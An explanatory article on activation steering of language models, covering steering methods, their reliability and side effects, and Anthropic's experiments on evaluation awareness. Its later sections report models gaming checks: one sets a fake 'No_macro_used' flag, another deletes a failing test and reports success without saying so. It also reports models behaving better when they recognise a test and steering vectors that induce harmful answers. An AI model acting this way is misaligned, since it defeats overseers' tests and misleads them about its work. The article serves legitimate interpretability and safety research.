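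A projection of 0 is not always neutral. If ordinary reviews have an average projection of 3, setting every projection to 0 makes them all look unusually negative, so setting it to 3 would be safer. The model may also contain another copy of the same information elsewhere, as Jiang found when deleting single probe directions.

Sparse autoencoders also provide steering vectors. To change a feature from its current level $f_i$ to a chosen level $c$, the engineer adds $(c - f_i)\,d_i$, where $d_i$ is the feature's direction. For example, raising a feature from 1 to 10 means adding $9d_i$. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge direction came from a sparse autoencoder feature. This method doesn't require contrasting texts, but the engineer has to test what strengthening the feature does, because the texts that activate it show only what it responds to.

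### Steering only when a condition holds

A vector that makes a model refuse harmful requests can make it refuse harmless ones too. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, give the example of a small Qwen model that, with such a vector, declined to name two countries that use the euro. Their solution is to use a second vector, $c$, as a switch. In its basic form, the rule is

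$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \alpha v & \text{if } \dfrac{|h \cdot c|}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert} > \theta \\[2mm] h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The fraction measures how closely the activation lines up with $c$, on a scale from 0 to 1. If $c$ is (0, 1) and the threshold $\theta$ is 0.8, the activation (1, 2) scores 0.89 and turns steering on, while (2, 1) scores 0.45 and doesn't. The model can apply this test at one layer and the steering vector at others. Once steering is on, it continues for the rest of the reply.

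To build the refusal vector, Lee and colleagues made 10,000 pairs by combining 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of refusals and of helpful answers. To build the switch, they contrasted 4,050 harmful prompts with ordinary ones. With the switch in place, the Qwen model did answer the question about the euro, although it incorrectly named the European Union as a country, before any others. Developers can also combine switches into rules, such as refusing anything about hate speech or adult content, or refusing anything that isn't about legal advice.

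The switch is a simple probe, so it can make the same mistakes as other probes. If it misses a harmful request with unfamiliar wording, the steering never starts.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes several later versions. SafeSwitch uses a trained probe to turn steering on or off, and AdaSteer adjusts the strength to the input. AlphaSteer learns a change that depends on the activation and is constrained to leave harmless requests almost unaffected. *ALTSTEER*'s own method steers towards a constructive alternative as well as a refusal. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) also limits the size of the change. A classifier first checks whether the prompt is about shutting the model down. If so, the program tries up to five strengths and uses the smallest one that changes the response enough.

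### Persona vectors

Writing contrasting examples by hand is slow if a developer wants to track many character traits. Chen and colleagues automated this step in 2025 with persona vectors. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of a trait, such as flattery. A language model turns the description into instructions that encourage the trait, instructions that discourage it, and questions that should bring out the difference. The target model answers the questions under both sets of instructions. The persona vector is the average activation for replies that show the trait minus the average for replies that don't.

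Developers can subtract the vector to suppress a trait, or monitor the trait during a conversation by projecting activations onto the vector. In later work described in the textbook, researchers extracted ten vectors, one for each end of the "Big Five" personality dimensions used in psychology, and added them together to control several traits at once.

Persona vectors can also be useful before fine-tuning, which may change a model's character in ways that nobody intended. For each training prompt $x_i$, a developer can compare the reply in the dataset, $y_i$, with the reply the model would have given anyway, $\hat y_i$:

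$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h(x_i, y_i) - h(x_i, \hat y_i)\big)\cdot v$$

A reply's projection on a persona vector is $h \cdot v$, where $h$ is the average activation over the reply and $v$ is the persona vector scaled to length 1. Suppose the dataset's replies have an average projection of 5 on the flattery vector and the model's own replies to the same prompts have an average of 2. The difference of 3 is a warning that training on the dataset may make the model more flattering. The model's own replies are a useful baseline because some prompts tend to produce flattery from any model. An average can hide a few very bad examples, so it helps to check the individual differences too.

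If the warning is serious but the developer still needs the dataset, they can steer during training by adding the vector for the trait they want to avoid. In the example, training would normally change the model's parameters until its replies had a projection of about 5. Adding $3v$ throughout training already raises the projection to about 5, so training should change the parameters less in that direction. When the developer stops adding the vector after training, the projection should return to about 2.

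That description is idealised, because training can still change the layers after the steered one. If the vector also contains something useful, the model may fail to learn that as well.

Both uses assume that fine-tuning moves activations along directions that affect behaviour. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code, which can make a model behave badly in unrelated areas too. They then ran the original and trained models on the same prompts and averaged the differences in their activations. Adding this average to the original model's activations made it misbehave in unrelated areas without changing its parameters, so the vector captured at least part of what training had done.

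### Keeping an activation within a range

Lu and colleagues used a similar procedure to study the helpful assistant that a chatbot plays by default. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a ghost. They used five versions of the instructions for each character, which gave 1,200 replies per character. Their "assistant axis" is the average activation for the model's normal replies minus the average for the characters it fully adopted.

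Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to adopt other personas. When Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. With steering, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

The models also drifted along the axis without steering. In simulated conversations, they stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it when users described emotional problems or asked about the nature of AI. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues had a model play a character in one turn and sent it a harmful request in the next. The farther the first reply was from the assistant end, the more likely the second was to be harmful, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52.

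Constantly steering towards the assistant end reduced harmful answers, but Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, notes that it could also harm the model's abilities. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which changes an activation only when its projection falls below a threshold $\tau$:

$$h' = h - v\,\min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

With $v$ = (0.6, 0.8) and $\tau$ = 3, the activation (1, 2) has a projection of 2.2, which is 0.8 below $\tau$. The formula adds $0.8v$ and gives (1.48, 2.64), whose projection is 3. It leaves an activation with a projection of 4.2 unchanged. The cap is a minimum here, but the same idea can set a maximum.

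Capping one layer wasn't enough, so Lu and colleagues capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the later half of the network. They set the threshold at the 25th percentile of the projections in their collection of normal and in-character replies. On jailbreaks that assign the model a persona, this cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. In longer simulated conversations, capping also stopped Qwen from encouraging a user's belief that they were awakening the model's consciousness, and Llama from supporting a distressed user's thoughts of self-harm.

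The 60% figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold by comparing results on the same kinds of test. Before capping, the jailbreaks worked 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so after a 60% reduction more than a quarter would still succeed. Capping may also be less selective than it sounds, because the average normal reply has a projection close to the chosen threshold. The cap therefore probably alters many ordinary activations slightly, even if the replies hardly change.

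## How reliable is steering, and what else does it change?

Most steering results from 2023 were averages, such as the average probability that Llama 2 would accept changes to itself. An average can rise even if steering has the opposite effect on many prompts. For example, if a vector raises a behaviour's score by 3 on six prompts and lowers it by 2 on four others, the average change is still +1.

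Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect of steering on each prompt separately. They applied contrastive activation addition to Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they measured the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, then fitted a straight line to these differences. If the difference is −1 at strength −1, 0.5 at strength 0 and 2 at strength 1, the slope is 1.5. A negative slope means that adding the vector makes the answer that shows the behaviour less likely.

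In several datasets, nearly half of the questions had negative slopes. Part of the variation came from the answer labels. Tan and colleagues had balanced the answer letters in the training data, but some vectors still worked much better when the target answer was "B", and others when it was "A". More balancing can't fix this, because the model itself responds unevenly to the vectors.

The same behaviours tended to be hard to steer in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The difficulty therefore seems to depend more on the behaviour, or the questions about it, than on the model.

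Tan and colleagues also added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked without these instructions usually worked with them too, though less well on average. They tended to transfer worse the more the instructions changed the model's unsteered behaviour. This is awkward for developers, who often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

### Training differences that cancel out

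Braun looked in the training activations for the cause of unreliable steering, using 36 behaviours and Llama 2 7B Chat. Each steering vector came from 250 training pairs and was tested on 500 new questions. Steering had the opposite of its intended effect on about a third of the test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

Steering worked better when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions. Braun measured their alignment with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors pointing opposite ways. Here are two hypothetical behaviours, each with two training pairs whose differences have length 1.

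| Differences | Steering vector (average) | Length of vector | Cosine with each difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6) | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.32 | 0.32 |

In the second row, the two differences mostly cancel. Adding (0.1, 0.3) moves an activation only 0.1 in the direction of the first pair's difference, and 0.3 at a right angle to it. Braun's data show the same pattern. The individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable.

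Braun added each vector without rescaling it, so behaviours with conflicting differences had shorter vectors and received weaker steering. Weaker steering could explain smaller effects, but it wouldn't by itself shift half of the questions in the wrong direction.

Steering also worked better when positive and negative examples were well separated along the vector. Braun measured this by projecting the activations onto the vector and calculating

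$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(s_+^2 + s_-^2)}}$$

where $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the average projections of the two groups and $s_+$ and $s_-$ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, $d'$ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If both standard deviations are 2, $d'$ is only 1, and the overlap is large.

None of the seven kinds of training prompt that Braun compared fixed the problem. Some added an instruction or five worked examples to each question. The resulting vectors differed a lot, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but no kind of prompt was clearly best. With each kind, steering moved 29% to 43% of test questions the wrong way.

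This result also suggests that directional agreement doesn't fully explain how reliable steering is. Instructions and worked examples made the training differences agree much more, yet steering was no more reliable. These additions may have made the differences agree on something other than the behaviour, such as the presence of an encouraging instruction. Low agreement is a useful warning sign when comparing behaviours, but raising agreement isn't enough to make a vector reliable.

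### Which behaviours can be steered?

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested steering on free text rather than multiple-choice answers. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, and GPT-4.1 scored each reply from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the target behaviour. They also compared steering to prompting, where the prompt told the model who to be.

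| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results for writing style were mixed. Steering could produce double spacing but often failed at writing in capitals.

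Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's dispositions but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate Marie Curie. That is plausible, but they steered only at layer 15, and some of the weaker behaviours might have worked better at another layer.

Steering also made the replies worse. Their average relevance to the question was 44, compared with about 80 for prompted replies, and average coherence fell from about 88 to 49. These averages seem to include strengths too high for practical use, since Bas and Novak tried values from 1 to 20 and quality dropped sharply as strength increased. The steered behaviour peaked at low to moderate strengths, then faded as the text became incoherent.

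Bas and Novak also tested whether a larger gap between positive and negative examples predicts better steering, and found almost no correlation (−0.045) across the 50 behaviours. This doesn't necessarily contradict Braun, who divided the gap by the spread to get $d'$, while Bas and Novak used the gap alone. A larger gap can come with a smaller $d'$. For example, $d'$ is 1 for two groups whose centres are 4 apart, each with a standard deviation of 4, but it is 4 for two groups whose centres are 2 apart, each with a standard deviation of 0.5.

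The measures of success differ too. Braun measured how much steering changed the answer, whereas Bas and Novak used the final score, which can be high for a trait the model already shows without steering. Bas and Novak also describe their gap in one place as a difference in activations and in another as a difference in trait scores, so it is unclear which one they measured. Their result is a good reason not to choose vectors by the raw gap, but it is only weak evidence about $d'$.

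### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison in *AxBench*, using the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. For each layer they tested, they took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and tried to get the model to work each one into its answers to unrelated instructions.

A language model gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them gets 0 overall. An answer with 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. The researchers also tested how well some of the methods detect a concept in text.

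| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, which trains a small change to activations | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Weights of a linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

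Prompting was the best way to change the output, and its advantage was greater with the larger model. The probe detected concepts almost as well as any method but was nearly useless for steering. With every steering method, stronger steering made the model follow its instructions less well.

The data put the difference of means at a disadvantage. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples, while the Gemma model being steered wrote the negative ones in response to different instructions, so the difference between the two averages includes the difference between the models' writing styles. Carefully matched pairs might have produced better vectors. *AxBench* also mostly tests inserting topics, and Bas and Novak's results suggest that steering does relatively better on personality.

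Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that *AxBench* was unfair to sparse autoencoders. When Wu and colleagues chose features by detection alone, the AUROC rose to 0.917 but the steering score fell to 0.157. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used a supervised procedure to select and label the features, and got close to the benchmark's LoRA score. LoRA still scored well below prompting, so an engineer who can get the wanted behaviour from a prompt has little reason to start with a vector.

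### Sixty-seven behaviours at once

A vector that makes a model's answers more thorough may also make the model more cautious, or less likely to refuse. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured such side effects for 67 behaviours, ranging from concision to detecting harmful intent, in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B.

They first checked that each vector changed its own behaviour, which left 52 usable vectors for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen. They then ran each vector on 96 prompts, including coding tasks, angry customers and borderline harmful requests. For each prompt, they generated four replies at each of five strengths, within a range that kept the text readable. This produced about 128,000 replies per model. Another language model scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, from 1 to 4. The slope of each score against steering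 strength shows how much steering one behaviour changes another.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. Over the full range of steering strengths, the median significant effect was a modest 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, but some effects exceeded a whole point. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards taking the initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent affected only 9.

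A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in the side effects. It ranges from brief replies to replies in which the model explains more, offers more help and takes more initiative. Many apparently separate side effects are therefore versions of the same change. Reply length alone explained at most 19% of the effects, so the pattern wasn't just longer answers getting higher scores.

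Side effects of steering often aren't mutual. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of traits where steering towards each significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases.

Cosine similarity between two steering vectors, the usual way to predict side effects, is the same in both directions, so it can't predict that A's effect on B is positive while B's effect on A is negative. The best version of this check explained at most 23% of the variation. A vector with a low cosine similarity to the refusal vector could still change refusals.

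Ong and colleagues' alternative uses a steering vector for the behaviour being changed and a probe for the behaviour that might be affected. The predicted effect of steering behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$ is

$$\hat M_{ij} = r_j^\top W v_i$$

where $v_i$ is the steering vector, $W$ is a matrix that estimates how a change at the steered layer will look a few layers later, and $r_j$ is the probe's weight vector at that later layer. They fitted $W$ and the probes using 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary replies, without steering the model at all.

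A small example shows how this allows for opposite signs. Suppose $W$ leaves vectors unchanged, and the two behaviours have these vectors and probes:

| Behaviour | Steering vector | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Disclosing uncertainty | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0.5, 1) |

Steering towards thoroughness raises the uncertainty score by 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 1 = 0.5. Steering towards disclosing uncertainty lowers the thoroughness score, changing it by −0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = −0.6. The cosine between the steering vectors is −0.6, so someone relying on it alone would wrongly conclude that each behaviour suppresses the other.

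Among the 10% of side effects that the method predicted would be largest, it predicted the sign correctly in 68% to 78% of cases. Always guessing the more common sign would have been correct in 50% to 58%. The method was worse at predicting size. Almost any vector easily disturbs certain behaviours, and assuming that the largest side effects would be on those behaviours was more accurate than using the method, although finding out which behaviours they are requires steering experiments.

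The forecast gets the sign wrong in more than a fifth of flagged cases, so it can't replace testing, but it can help a developer decide what to test first. The tests covered only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that probes could recognise reliably. The scores also depend on the language model that judged the replies. A second model largely agreed with the judge, but human ratings confirmed the judge's ordering for only four of fifteen main behaviours.

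### Would another vector have done the same?

Even when a vector labelled "honesty" makes a model more honest, the effect may not be specific to that vector. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested this with a vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from simply agreeing with the user. Across 128 questions, steering raised the model's preference for the better answer by an average of 4.23 logits.

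They compared this with 960 other vectors of three kinds. To make the comparison fair, they scaled every vector until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount.

| Comparison vectors (320 of each) | Effect that 95% stayed below | Number that beat the real vector | Share with a cosine above 0.5 to the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
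| Random mixtures of the eight directions in which activations vary most | 3.84 | 0 | 8% |
| Averages of the training differences with random signs | 4.12 | 4 | 25% |

Luo and colleagues found that random directions had an average effect of 1.12, or 26.5% of the real vector's. In Ong and colleagues' tests, random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points. The two studies score effects on different scales, but the strength of the random vectors probably also contributes to the gap, since Luo and colleagues made each one strong enough to disturb the model as much as the real vector did.

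The real vector clearly beat the first two groups but narrowly missed the strict threshold that Luo and colleagues had set in advance for the third. The third group is a harder test because its vectors come from the same training pairs, with a random choice of which text in each pair counts as positive. Swapping the texts in a pair flips the sign of their difference, but random flips don't always remove the original direction. For example, if 100 differences all equal (1, 0) and 45 are flipped, the sum is (10, 0), which gives the original vector when rescaled to length 1. The four vectors that beat the real one all had cosines above 0.8 with it, so they were close copies, and missing the threshold is only weak evidence against the real vector.

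Even vectors with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the real vector produced 73% of its effect on average. A big change in behaviour therefore doesn't prove that an engineer has found exactly the right direction.

Luo and colleagues also required the vector to do well on the questions where it worked worst, and it failed this test against all three groups. Although the average increase was 4.23, the vector shifted results in the wrong direction by about 1.5 or more on at least seven of the 128 questions.

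In another test, Luo and colleagues checked whether steering makes a model correct users' mistakes or simply disagree more. They wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user was right and one in which the user was wrong, and tested Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite with two automatic ways of scoring the answers. When the user was wrong, steering helped in all four combinations of model and scoring method. In three of them it also made the model do worse when the user was right, which would not have shown up in a test with only mistaken users. Steering may therefore have made the model more likely to disagree, rather than to check the facts.

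When people rated free-text replies, DeepSeek with steering gave the correct fact 17 percentage points more often when the user was wrong, and did no worse when the user was right. Qwen, which had produced the only good result in the automatic evaluation, improved by less than 2 points.

A vector for switching from English to French passed the full comparison with other vectors on both models, so the standard can be met. Luo and colleagues caution that even this result depends on statistical assumptions, and that small errors in them could overturn it.

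### Vectors that spread bad behaviour

A vector can also be much more harmful than its source suggests. Cao and colleagues repeated their experiment with vectors from insecure-code training on five more models, adding each vector at three times its natural size at a few layers of the original model. The table shows the share of harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a standard test, that got a harmful and coherent answer.

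| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

The requests covered subjects unrelated to insecure code, such as disinformation and illegal goods. For Qwen3.5-27B, vectors from training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also increased harmful answers. The steered models put less irrelevant code in their harmful answers than the fine-tuned models did, which could make the problem harder to notice.

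Cao and colleagues conclude that steering with a vector can be more dangerous than the fine-tuning the vector came from. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they multiplied the vector by three. In separate tests on Qwen3.5-27B, the vector at its natural size produced harmful answers to 0.3% of requests. The share peaked at 37.4% when the strength was 2.5 and fell to zero at 5, where the model wrote mostly nonsense. A safety test at a single strength could therefore miss the problem.

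Fine-tuning didn't increase Llama's and Gemma's harmful answers on this test, but the vector did. Steering this strongly may have weakened their refusals more generally. Cao and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues in which even random vectors made models more willing to answer harmful requests. However, vectors from training on secure code didn't cause comparable increases in Cao and colleagues' own tests, so the vector's content also matters.

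Steering for a harmless purpose can also make a model less safe. Cao and colleagues describe a study by Xiong and colleagues in which vectors for reducing needless refusals, or for making a model write in a data format such as JSON, made jailbreaks more successful. Developers who add a vector to a model that has already passed its safety tests need to rerun those tests with the vector applied at the strength they plan to use.

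## What have developers learned by reading and steering their own models?

Developers test a model for dangerous behaviour before they release it, often by putting it in an invented situation where it could do something wrong. A model that recognises the test may behave better than it would in real use, and running more tests of the same kind won't reveal the difference.

Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how serious this problem can be. The company wrote 100 honeypots, situations designed to tempt a model. In one, the model could delete audit files that linked its supplier recommendations to payments it had received. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of the 100, but it showed evaluation awareness more than 80% of the time, writing that the situation looked like a test.

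Anthropic tried to find out whether its model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. The researchers suppressed this recognition inside the model and ran the tests again.

### Which features grew during training?

Anthropic began by running an early version and the final version of Sonnet 4.5 on the same test prompts, and used a sparse autoencoder to list the features whose activity had increased most between the two. Four of them seemed related to recognising a test, and were labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety".

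Other features had become less active on the honeypots, including one for mystical-sounding and often harmful AI characters. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model's behaviour had really improved. Both may have happened in the same training, so the good test results could have two causes.

A second method exaggerates the difference between two models. It changes the logits for the next token:

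$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{new}} - z_{\text{old}})$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a token whose logit rose from 1 in the old model to 3 in the new one gets a logit of 5. When Anthropic amplified the difference between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 in this way, the replies mentioned being tested more often, and often earlier in the text. This happened even in a case where Sonnet 4.5 had treated the situation as real. Anthropic suggests that Sonnet 4.5 may sometimes represent a situation as a test without writing that it is one.

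### Suppressing the recognition of a test

The main experiment used 14 vectors. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, including the four above. The other four were differences in activations between paired short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario." and "The following is a real scenario."

The researchers then steered the model away from one vector at a time, at every token, and reran the honeypots. By trial and error, they looked for a steering strength that had a visible effect without garbling the text, and they left out replies that a classifier marked as nonsense. For comparison, they did the same with ten random features scaled to the same length as the others.

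| Model | Replies that mention a test | Replies with misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, no steering | Over 80% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, test-related vector suppressed | Fewer, with every vector | 0% to 9%, depending on the vector |
| Sonnet 4.5, random feature suppressed | Slightly fewer | 0% |
| Sonnet 4, no steering | – | About 11% |

The model never misbehaved when steered with random features. If each feature was tested on all 100 prompts, that makes about 1,000 replies, so chance is unlikely to explain 8 or 9 cases in 100. The effect is still small, since even with the most effective vector, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often than Sonnet 4 did without steering.

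In one honeypot, the model had been sharing its company's techniques with students, and a maintenance window gave it a chance to delete the files without leaving a record. Without steering, it refused to delete them and didn't mention a test. With one of the test-related vectors suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that recognising a test can affect the model's behaviour even when it doesn't mention the test. However, the steered model wrote no reasoning about the deletion, whereas the unsteered model usually writes some when it misbehaves. Anthropic concedes that steering may simply have made the model reason less well.

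Suppressing the vectors had less effect on other tests. The model had mentioned a test in all 50 situations that tempted it to sabotage research, and suppressing the vectors raised misbehaviour there from zero to a few percent. In tests about financial crime, misbehaviour stayed at zero. An earlier version of the model was more sensitive, and some vectors made it misbehave on the honeypots more often than Sonnet 4 did.

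Anthropic also tried the vectors in longer conversations, where another AI model played the user and invented the situation as it went. Several vectors made the model behave worse, mostly by following harmful instructions. In one conversation, the model had to train a content filter and found user data marked "Do Not Use". Normally it left the data out. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it used the data while writing that this violated the policy.

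### What else do these vectors suppress?

The most important objection to these experiments is that a vector for recognising tests might also contain something about right and wrong. Suppose the first number in an activation represents "this is a test" and the second represents "this would be dishonest". If the activation is (2, 2) and the engineer subtracts twice the vector (0.6, 0.8), the result is (0.8, 0.4). Both signals are weaker, but the dishonesty signal has fallen further, and any extra misbehaviour could come from that drop.

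Steering with random features shows that a disturbance of the same size isn't enough to cause misbehaviour, but it can't settle this question, because a random feature is unlikely to contain much about either tests or dishonesty. Anthropic replies that the pairs of prompts don't refer to good or bad behaviour, and that the texts which activate the chosen features don't seem to be about ethics.

That reply is more convincing for the "fake or suspicious content" vector, which had some of the strongest effects in the long conversations, because a model that is worse at noticing suspicious content might also be worse at noticing fraud. It is less convincing for the vector for fictional versus real situations, which also increased several kinds of bad behaviour.

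Anthropic therefore looked for the same connection without any steering. It sampled ten replies to each of the 100 honeypots from the earlier version of the model and excluded those that mentioned a test. In the remaining replies, the activity of the four features predicted misalignment only slightly better than chance. The features may therefore affect ordinary behaviour, but they explain little of why some replies are misaligned.

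Results from a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, are another reason not to generalise from Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in Opus 4.5, the model mentioned tests less often but misbehaved hardly any more than before. Unlike Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 had been trained on prompts resembling honeypots. It may have learned to behave well when a situation looked like a honeypot, while Opus 4.5 learned good behaviour that was less tied to such situations. The models differed in too many other ways to be sure.

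### Turning activations into words

Counting how often a model mentions being tested misses the cases where it recognises a test without mentioning it. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used an activation verbaliser, which describes an activation in ordinary language. It applied the verbaliser to activations at the colon after the word "Assistant", just before each reply, where the model often stores information about what it will write next.

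In one test, the model played an assistant at a credit union, and small hints suggested that the user might be planning suicide. In its reasoning, the model treated the user as a person in distress, and in its reply it gently offered a crisis line. The verbaliser's description of the model's activations called the conversation an AI safety test.

After Anthropic removed conversations that openly referred to an evaluation, 83.0% of the model's remaining turns showed no evaluation awareness, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed awareness, mostly unstated. Only seven of about 2,700 turns from real use of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, showed it. So the verbaliser doesn't describe everything as a test, but routine coding is very different from a staged conversation about suicide risk. Anthropic notes that false signs of awareness might be more common in real conversations with higher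 stakes.

The share depends heavily on what one counts. A long test can contain several conversations, and 28.7% of those conversations had at least one turn with unstated awareness. This appears to be the source of the "about 29 percent" in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, which describes it as a share of transcripts. Awareness was especially common in tests about shutting the model down, giving it a lot of autonomy, or letting it discover wrongdoing. Developers would most want to trust these tests, although Anthropic saw no obvious difference in how well the model behaved in them.

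How does anyone know that a description is correct? A natural language autoencoder, a method from May 2026, adds a partial check. One model $V$ describes the activation $h$ in words, and a second model $R$ tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone:

$$\hat h = R\big(V(h)\big)$$

If $\hat h$ is close to $h$, the description must have preserved much of the information in the activation. The description is text that anyone can read, unlike the features of a sparse autoencoder.

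A description can contain false statements even when $R$ reconstructs the activation well from it. Suppose $V$ writes "a safety test run by a French company" when the activation contains nothing about France. If $R$ has learned to ignore nationalities, the invented detail won't make the reconstruction worse. The two models could also come to use a phrase in a way that helps $R$ but misleads a human reader. And since $V$ is a language model, it may fill gaps with whatever usually appears in similar texts. A description is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to check by other means.

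Anthropic tried such a check on Mythos Preview, using a probe for evaluation awareness built from pairs of prompts that did or didn't present a situation as a test. The probe was noisy, and its scores correlated only weakly with the verbaliser's descriptions, so either at least one of the methods is often wrong or they measure different things. Anthropic is more confident in the results for conversations where both methods gave a strong signal, including the one at the credit union.

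### Reading about cheating during training

The verbaliser also revealed cases that look more like cheating than caution. During training, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros, a kind of script. It used them anyway and added a line at the top of its program that set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true, which had no effect on the program. The verbaliser's descriptions of the model's activations at that line referred to a signal for potential checkers and a trick to hide intent from them, though the model's written text did not mention a checker.

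In a second case, Anthropic told the model to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, writing in its reasoning that deleting a file didn't count as modifying it. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbaliser's descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of the tokens and included a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests".

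A sparse autoencoder feature for knowingly breaking rules was active during the deletion, but Anthropic found no feature for thinking about a grader. Anthropic trusts the verbaliser here because the same theme came up at so many tokens, and suspects the autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature. But a verbaliser that tends to mention graders by mistake would also do so repeatedly, so the repetition is weaker evidence than it seems. The task's instructions had also mentioned a reward for passing tests, so the topic was already in the model's input. Anthropic didn't test whether these representations affected the model's behaviour.

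In both cases the suspicious act was visible in the transcript. The activations added a possible reason for it, which could help a developer tell a deliberate trick from a careless mistake.

### A second steering experiment

Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview with three new vectors. An automated system wrote the pairs of prompts behind them:

- In the first, an agent either recognised or didn't recognise that it was being tested.
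- In the second, somebody either was or wasn't monitoring the outputs.
- In the third, an agent either did or didn't behave differently when observed.

The control vectors were better controls than random directions because, like the vectors being tested, they came from pairs of similar sentences. One pair contrasted a train arriving at a station with a train leaving it. Anthropic steered at every layer with about the highest strength that kept the text normal.

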